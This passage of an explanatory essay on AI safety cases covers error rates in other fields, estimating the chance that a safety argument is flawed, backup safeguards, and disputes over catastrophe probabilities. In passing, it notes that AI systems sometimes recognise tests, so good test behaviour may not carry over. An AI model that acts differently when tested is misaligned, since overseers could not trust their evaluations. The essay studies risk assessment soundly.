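Nobody has measured how often AI safety cases are flawed, but Ord and colleagues collect error rates from other fields. Journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

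These rates don't transfer directly to safety cases. Many of the statistical errors came from rounding or copying and may not have affected any conclusion, and a paper can have a serious flaw and never be retracted. But the rates make it hard to believe that the chance of a flaw in a complicated safety argument is close to one in a billion. The failure of OpenAI's safety case in September is more relevant, but we can't calculate a rate from it without knowing how many such cases the company had written.

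Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a flaw by dividing the argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

If the theory, model and calculation behind an argument have a 99.9%, 99% and 99.9% chance of being sound, the chance of a flaw is about 1.2%. In an AI safety case, the theory might be that good behaviour in tests carries over to real use, and the model might be a list of the routes to harm. Both are doubtful at present, because AI systems sometimes recognise tests, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Calculations can also fail for mundane reasons. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

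A flaw in the argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. But when an estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. For the same reason, someone with an argument for an extremely high estimate, such as a 99.9% chance of catastrophe, should lower it to allow for mistakes in the argument.

A second argument lowers the risk if it could still be sound when the first is flawed. The water company's proof about the pump and its record of successful drills are fairly independent, because the operators can stop poisoned water even if somebody has misjudged the flow. Two safety cases based on the same list of hazards are not, since both omit any hazard the list leaves out.

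Effort should go to the assumptions most likely to be wrong. Having a computer check every step of a proof nearly eliminates mistakes in the mathematics, but it can't detect a hazard missing from the specification. An engineer who spends a week looking for other ways to reach the pump would probably improve the water company's safety case more than another 30,000 tests of the limiter. Simpler systems also help because there are fewer places to look for missed hazards.

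Developers can also reduce the harm that would follow if their argument were wrong. For any limit L, they need

P(X | not A) × P(not A) < L

If the limit on the chance of catastrophe is one in a million and the safety argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 1 in 10,000. The developer therefore needs safeguards that would almost certainly still prevent catastrophe if the main reason for thinking the system safe were false.

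### Whether these probabilities mean anything

The correction requires guessing two more probabilities, and some critics doubt that such numbers mean anything for an event that has never happened. The probability of heads describes how often a coin lands heads over many tosses, but the first superintelligence can be built only once, so nobody can measure how often it would lead to catastrophe.

Two longtime sceptics of environmental doomsaying, writing in Breakthrough Journal, also distrust "p(doom)", shorthand for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. They want people to examine how AI could cause a disaster, and the assumptions and mathematics behind seemingly precise claims about it. A good safety case would provide much of this, because the developer has to list the routes to disaster and state the assumptions. But their demand applies equally to seemingly precise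 claims of safety, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe.

They also think the debate pays too much attention to extinction. They cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads, though such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or more. Limits that begin at thousands of deaths would cover this outcome, and analysts have more historical evidence about disasters that kill thousands.

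*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of uncertain probabilities by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who opposed its fatal launch in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and analysts have to derive them from experts' qualitative judgements. People still need them when they have to choose between options, including doing nothing. The paper considers the difference between *Challenger* and AI to be one of degree. That is fair, but the difference is large, because shuttles had already flown 24 missions and engineers could examine the recovered boosters.

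A decision often requires only a bound on the probability. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a system fails when every defensible estimate lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and passes when they all lie between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. A more precise estimate is needed only when the range includes the limit. The range must also allow for the chance that the arguments behind the estimates are flawed, which will usually raise its upper end.

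Structured expert judgement is one way to produce such a range. Analysts divide the problem into smaller questions and ask each expert privately for a range of answers. They also ask similar questions whose answers they can check. If an expert gives 20 ranges that should each have a 90% chance of containing the true value, but only ten contain it, the expert is overconfident and the analysts can give that expert's answers to the main questions less weight. This method exposes some bad judgement, but a good record of making estimates about ordinary cyberattacks is only weak evidence that an expert can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

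Some decision rules need even less. Suppose an extra safeguard costs £10 million and would halve the chance of a £100 billion disaster. It is worth buying if the chance of disaster without it is above 1 in 5,000, so people need only decide whether the risk exceeds that threshold. If credible estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, a developer that plans for the highest would buy the safeguard.

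Planning for the worst estimate gives great influence to whoever makes the most alarming one. The extreme case is "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody can justify almost any demand by describing a large enough disaster, however improbable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer to people who accept those estimates, but it won't persuade sceptics who consider them meaningless.

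Sceptics may find it easier to accept precautions that are better on any estimate. The water company can choose the small lye tank without estimating a probability, because that tank makes a mass poisoning impossible however often the agent orders dangerous doses. But if the small tank would run dry every afternoon, the company has to weigh the benefit of a larger one against the danger, which requires at least a range for the probability of a poisoning.
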